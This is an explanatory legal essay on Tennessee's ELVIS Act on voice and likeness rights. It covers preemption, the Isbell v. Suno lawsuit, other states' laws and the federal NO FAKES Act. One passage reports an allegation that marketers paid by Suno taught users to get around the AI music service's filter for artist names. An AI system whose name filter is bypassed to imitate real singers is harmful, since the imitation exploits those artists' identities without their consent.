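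The challenger would also need someone to sue. Private plaintiffs bring the civil claims, and in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021) the Supreme Court refused to let abortion providers sue state judges and clerks to block a Texas law enforced through private lawsuits. But the Tennessee Act also carries a criminal penalty, so a speaker with a credible fear of prosecution could sue the prosecutor.

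### Copyright preemption

Some defendants may be able to defeat a claim under the Act without relying on the First Amendment, by showing that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, it. Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts state claims that concern the subject matter of copyright and assert rights equivalent to a copyright owner's. Federal law also preempts a state law that obstructs Congress's goals, which is called conflict preemption.

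Congress dealt with sound-alikes in section 114(b). The owner of a recording can stop others from copying its actual sounds, but cannot stop a new recording made independently, even if the new sounds "imitate or simulate" the old ones. A House committee explained that this holds even when a performer sets out to imitate another as exactly as possible.

Fowler and Fowler treat section 114(b) as a gap that Tennessee needed to fill. A defendant could argue instead that Congress chose to leave imitation unrestricted and that no state may reverse that choice. Fowler and Fowler's reading fits the text better, because the section limits the rights of people who own recordings and gives nobody a right to impersonate a singer. The defendant's argument is stronger for cover versions. Federal law lets anyone record their own version of a released song if they pay a set royalty, but the ELVIS Act might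 let the original singer block that version for sounding too much like the original.

Courts have mostly allowed claims over imitated voices. In 1970, however, the Ninth Circuit rejected Nancy Sinatra's claim over an imitation of "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" in tire commercials, partly because the claim would have clashed with copyright law. The same court ruled for Midler in 1988, reasoning that a voice is not copyrightable, and rejected a preemption defense in 1992 when Tom Waits sued over an imitation in a snack-food commercial. *Landham v. Lewis Galoob Toys* (2000) is more important in Tennessee because it comes from the Sixth Circuit, which covers the state. An actor sued over a toy based on one of his film characters. The court held that copyright law did not displace the claim, although he lost for other reasons.

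Defendants do better when they reuse an existing work. Tushnet (2026), in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*, discusses *Delacruz v. Roc Nation*, a July decision by a federal court in California. A model who had posed for a swimwear campaign said she had agreed only to social media use, but the company put the pictures on billboards. The court held that copyright law displaced her publicity claim because the company had only redistributed copyrighted photographs. It drew on *Melendez v. Sirius XM Radio* (2022), in which the Second Circuit considered whether the defendant had extracted the plaintiff's name or likeness from the original work and used it separately.

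Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, thinks she would have let the model's claim proceed, but she objects to how courts generally handle these cases. She argues that section 301 is a bad fit for publicity claims, and that judges mix it with conflict preemption in a way that harms both.

The ELVIS Act covers both authentic recordings and simulations, so it will produce cases involving each. Rothman predicted that preemption would be a useful defense for people who use copyrighted works. If a record company licenses an old recording to a film and the singer objects, the company can argue that the singer is really trying to control a copyrighted work. Someone who clones the singer's voice to perform a new song has a much weaker preemption defense, because the clone separates the voice from any particular recording.

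### Isbell v. Suno

Suno has made both the free-speech and the preemption arguments in a federal court in Boston. On August 31, 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, who lives in Tennessee, sued the company with David Lowery of the band Cracker, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They want to represent musicians across fourteen states and Puerto Rico. None of the suit's seventeen counts is a copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*.

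The plaintiffs object to the songs Suno generates when a user types a musician's name. In one test, typing "jason isbell" produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell", with a written description and a picture of a paper bell. The plaintiffs say the vocals imitated Isbell's. They say they do not claim to own any genre or style. They also allege that marketers paid by Suno taught subscribers to get around its filter for names.

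The suit invokes the ELVIS Act without naming it. The Tennessee count in Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) cites sections 47-25-1101 to 47-25-1108 of the state code, which the Act amended, and adds a common-law claim. It uses the statute's old title, the Personal Rights Protection Act, but lists "voice" among the protected attributes, which the statute has covered only since 2024. By contrast, the Presley plaintiffs claim a violation of the ELVIS Act by name, according to So.

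The Tennessee count is only two paragraphs long and does not specifically identify the publication provision. In it, the plaintiffs describe the statute as a ban on using someone's identity "for commercial or advertising purposes", which is closest to the advertising provision. They mention the tool provision only when discussing how to organize the class, where they note its "primary purpose and knowledge requirement" and leave open whether they are relying on it.

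This makes the case a limited test of the Act. The plaintiffs argue that Suno exploits a musician's identity even when the song falls short of the performer's talent. But a song that resembles Isbell's style does not contain his "voice" as Tennessee defines it unless listeners can readily identify the sound as his. The use of his name is easier to prove, but only the advertising provision protects names, so the plaintiffs would need to connect that use to the promotion or sale of Suno's service. Their best evidence of that connection is the paid marketers.

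Suno moved to dismiss the suit on November 3. According to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, its lawyers compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" and argued that the First Amendment protects the use of artists' names as shorthand for a sound. Suno said its system turns a name into descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". If so, the name still affects the song, whereas Suno said in July that its filters "block or prevent" the use of specific artists' names as prompts.

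On preemption, Suno argued that Congress chose not to protect artistic style and that these claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime". The plaintiffs had anticipated this argument in the *Class Action Complaint*, writing that their publicity claim would be identical if every recording Suno used were in the public domain and citing *Landham* among other decisions. Their argument is stronger when a song identifiably imitates a singer's voice, while Suno's is stronger when a song shares only a genre, an instrument or a mood with the musician's work.

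On November 24 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that added sixteen musicians and estates, including The Chicks. Suno had argued that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, and the new plaintiffs include residents of ten more states. The amended complaint also covers Suno's newest model, v6, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs reply that a license for a recording does not include permission to use the performer's identity.

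Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day, but the order appears to be procedural. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, presents the order as a setback for Suno but reports that Kelley denied the motion "in light of the new filing". An amended complaint replaces the original, and judges routinely deny motions aimed at a complaint that is no longer in effect. Suno can raise free speech and preemption again in a new motion.

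## Have other states and Congress followed Tennessee?

The United States has no federal right of publicity, so the musicians suing Suno in Boston had to combine claims under many states' laws. Several of those laws are newer than Tennessee's. Illinois, California and New York have all passed laws on digital replicas since March 2024, and a bill in Congress uses some of the ELVIS Act's wording. But none of the three states adopted the whole Act, and the federal bill differs from it on most of the points that worry legal scholars.

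### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois came closest with a 2024 amendment to its Right of Publicity Act, which took effect on January 1, 2025. It forbids people to distribute a recording or video to the general public if they know it contains an unauthorized digital replica. As in Tennessee, the distributor need not have a commercial purpose. But the Illinois rule covers only replicas made with technology, so it excludes leaked phone calls and human impressions. Illinois also has no separate rule for cloning tools. A toolmaker is liable if it contributes to someone else's violation after learning of it, an idea also found in copyright law.

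California passed two laws in 2024, both narrower than Tennessee's. Assembly Bill 2602 voids a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica, if the clause does not describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. Assembly Bill 1836 lets the heirs of dead celebrities recover at least $10,000 from anyone who puts an unauthorized replica of the celebrity in a film or sound recording. Neither law gives living singers a claim against a stranger who posts a song using a clone of their voice, so they still depend on California's older statute and the common-law rule established in Midler.

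New York enacted a similar rule for performers' contracts in late 2024. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed two more laws, one strengthening consent requirements for replicas of the dead and the other requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. An advertisement could satisfy the disclosure law and still violate Tennessee's Act, or the reverse, because the disclosure law addresses deception rather than consent.

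| Law | Non-commercial uses | Toolmakers | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2024 | Yes, including genuine recordings | Yes, if the tool targets a particular person | Only so far as the First Amendment protects the use |
| Illinois, 2024 | Yes, but only digital replicas | Only for contributing to a known violation | Firmer: a list of exempt works that predates AI |
| California AB 1836, 2024 | Yes, but only replicas of the dead | No | Firmer: a fixed list with no First Amendment condition |
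| New York's law on dead performers, 2020 and 2025 | In some performances | No | Firmer: a fixed list |

Arkansas and Utah both extended older publicity statutes to AI imitations in 2025. Utah's amendment also covers software intended mainly for unauthorized imitation, which resembles Tennessee's tool provision. Both states' laws still focus on commercial use, so they are narrower than Tennessee's publication provision.

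The bill closest in wording to the ELVIS Act was introduced in Congress before Tennessee passed its law. Representatives María Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced the No AI FRAUD Act on January 10, 2024, the day Governor Lee announced his bill. It would have created liability for a "personalized cloning service", meaning technology whose "primary purpose or function" was to produce replicas of "particular, identified individuals". Tennessee's legislators added almost the same limit to their tool provision two months later. Tennessee was the first to enact this language, but the two bills probably had a common source, and the record companies, which supported both, are the most likely one.

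### What the NO FAKES Act would forbid

The main federal proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes it as taking cues from Tennessee's law. That is only partly right, because senators released a discussion draft in 2023, the year before Tennessee passed its Act, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) recounts. The Judiciary Committee's version does seem to borrow one recent addition from Tennessee. It counts "the commercial availability of a sound recording or audiovisual work" as a use that can prolong a dead person's right. Tennessee's Act uses the same phrase for the same purpose, and the bill introduced a month earlier did not include it.

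The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as the person. Shawn Barker's singing for Coca-Cola would not count as a replica, and neither would an embarrassing voicemail posted unaltered. The bill does not require a commercial purpose, so it would cover a free song in a cloned voice, and labeling the song as AI-generated would be no defense.

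The product rule is broader than Tennessee's. It would cover a product that meets any of three tests:

- its designers made it primarily to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people;
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that;
- its maker, or someone working with the maker, promotes it for that purpose.

These tests resemble federal copyright law's tests for devices that break digital locks. They would cover the website with five hundred celebrity voices, since the bill refers to an "individual or individuals". The promotion test could also cover a general music generator if its maker advertised it as a way to clone Drake's voice.

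Under the federal bill, a company that supplies a general generator that passes all three tests would not be liable for the replicas that people publish with it. Tennessee's publication provision has no equivalent protection. Suno could use the bill's protection against a federal claim over songs its users share.

### Notices, counter-notices and money

Unlike Tennessee's Act, the federal bill sets out a procedure, broadly modeled on copyright takedowns, for removing a cloned song from a website. The singer or their record company sends the platform's registered agent a notice identifying the song. The platform must remove the song as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible". Sites built around user uploads must also remove later copies that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file.

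The person who posted the song can send a counter-notice, but it must include a notarized signature, contact details and a sworn explanation of why the removal was a mistake. Unless the singer sues, the platform may restore the song after at least fourteen days, but it does not have to. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to give up anonymity for a chance of getting a lawful parody back online.

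Holland & Knight (2026) mention a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false counter-notice. The same penalty applies to false takedown notices, and it extends to people who never considered in good faith whether an exemption applied. That should deter some abuse, but platforms' incentives still favor removal. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, whereas one that deletes a lawful parody loses very little. NetChoice objected to this incentive and called the counter-notice system unworkable.

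The bill's damages rules would help ordinary people more than Tennessee's do. If pupils posted a clone of their teacher's voice, she would not have to prove lost income to recover $5,000 per work from each person found liable. If she won, the court would have to award her attorney's fees. The pupils could avoid liability by taking the recording down promptly once they knew it was unauthorized.

### Exemptions and the right after death

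The bill exempts replicas in news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting uses and advertisements for exempt works. Most of these exemptions do not depend on the First Amendment, which addresses Rothman's main complaint about Tennessee's list. The biographical exemption also covers works without images, so the radio play about Cash would have a much better defense. The exemption does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part, whether or not the producer intended that.

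Some uncertainty would remain. News and commentary must be "bona fide", and satire must be "consistent with the public interest", though people could disagree about whose interest counts. The biographical exemption partly returns to Tennessee's approach, because a producer who puts a cloned singer on a film's soundtrack can rely on it only where the First Amendment protects the use. This addresses Fowler and Fowler's example of a producer who clones a famous recording to avoid paying for it.

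The federal right would last for ten years after death, with five-year renewals for estates that show continued use, up to a maximum of seventy years after death. Presley's would expire in August 2047, whereas Tennessee's right has no final date. The committee added a procedure for people who died at least ten years before enactment, under which Presley's estate would have to register within ninety days of the law taking effect.

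### What the bill would leave of Tennessee's Act

*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects. The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but it would preserve any claim that existed on January 2, 2025. It would also preserve existing state claims against people who distribute products capable of making replicas.

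The ELVIS Act took effect six months before that date, so both its publication provision and its tool provision should survive. The Illinois law and both California laws took effect one day before it, which is probably not a coincidence. Provisions that states passed in 2025, such as those in Arkansas and Utah, would be vulnerable wherever they apply to expressive works. Tennessee might also be unable to extend its Act.

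This compromise protects Tennessee's singers but doesn't give companies the uniformity they wanted. A film studio could qualify for every federal exemption and still be sued in Tennessee, where it would have to raise a First Amendment defense. Suno could avoid liability under the federal product rule and still face claims from Presley's rights holders. NetChoice had reason to complain that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised".

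The federal bill classifies itself as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not use Section 230 to defeat a federal replica claim. The bill would not settle whether they can use it against a claim under the ELVIS Act.

### Cruz blocks the bill

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026, with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as its leading Republican sponsor. The Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) presents the vote as unanimous, but it was a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns that day, mostly about free speech. The technology industry was divided, with YouTube and TikTok supporting the bill.

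On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, Cruz asked whether the bill might apply to the AI images that President Trump shares or to satire from *The Onion*. The satire exemption makes a judgment against *The Onion* unlikely. A hasty takedown seems more likely, and the counter-notice rules would do little to reverse it quickly.

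Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". As of early December 2026, it had not become law, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### The 2025 fight over a moratorium

Blackburn and Cruz had already clashed over whether states should be able to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Blackburn argued that Tennessee needed the ELVIS Act's protections and that Congress should not suspend them before passing a federal replacement.

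The House text threatened the Act less than that argument suggests. It exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like other systems with comparable functions, and the ELVIS Act never mentions AI. The Cash trust's suit over a human singer would have been unaffected, and a suit against someone who posts a cloned song concerns publishing the song, not designing a model. The tool provision was more exposed because it regulates technology directly, but it too applies whether or not the technology uses AI.

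Blackburn still had reason for concern because the House text listed civil liability among the burdens that states could not place on AI systems. A company such as Suno would surely have argued that damages for its model's output were such a burden. The ELVIS Act would probably have survived, but Tennessee's singers might have spent years litigating whether they could use it against AI companies.

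At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. Their text allowed states to keep enforcing some laws, including those on rights of publicity and those protecting a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness", if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This was better for the ELVIS Act than the House text, though the condition gave defendants a new point to dispute.

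Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her as saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal rules on children's safety and privacy first. The compromise expressly mentioned voice rights, so the ELVIS Act alone does not explain her reversal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

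### The executive order of December 2025

After failing to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress, the Trump administration tried to discourage them by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on December 11, directs the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable despite the order unless a court or Congress intervenes.

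Tennessee's Act is an unlikely target of the order. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the order names only Colorado's AI Act and directs Commerce to look especially for laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures. The ELVIS Act does neither, and New York's disclosure rule for synthetic performers fits the description better.

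The task force could also sue under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade. LawAI, a research institute, notes that the order suggests such suits. A California toolmaker could argue that Tennessee is regulating its business from afar, although the Act treats local and distant companies alike, and in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, even though most of the pork came from other states. The administration would also be attacking a policy it favors, since the White House's own legislative framework for AI supports the NO FAKES Act, according to the RIAA.

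### The preemption proposals of 2026

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would displace state laws "related to AI development" for three years. This should leave most of the ELVIS Act alone, because the Act does not regulate training. The tool provision is again the most likely to be disputed. A developer who builds a Drake model and posts it online could call all of this AI development, although the Act would punish only the posting.

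Blackburn, who was by then running for governor of Tennessee, negotiated a different package with the White House. Her office said in June that the package would preempt state law in limited subject areas and include the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. This was consistent with her objection in 2025 to suspending state laws before federal ones were in place. The package's effect on the ELVIS Act would depend on whether the clause sparing older state laws survived the negotiations, and whether a broader preemption clause elsewhere in the package overrode it. According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump at an Oval Office meeting that summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.
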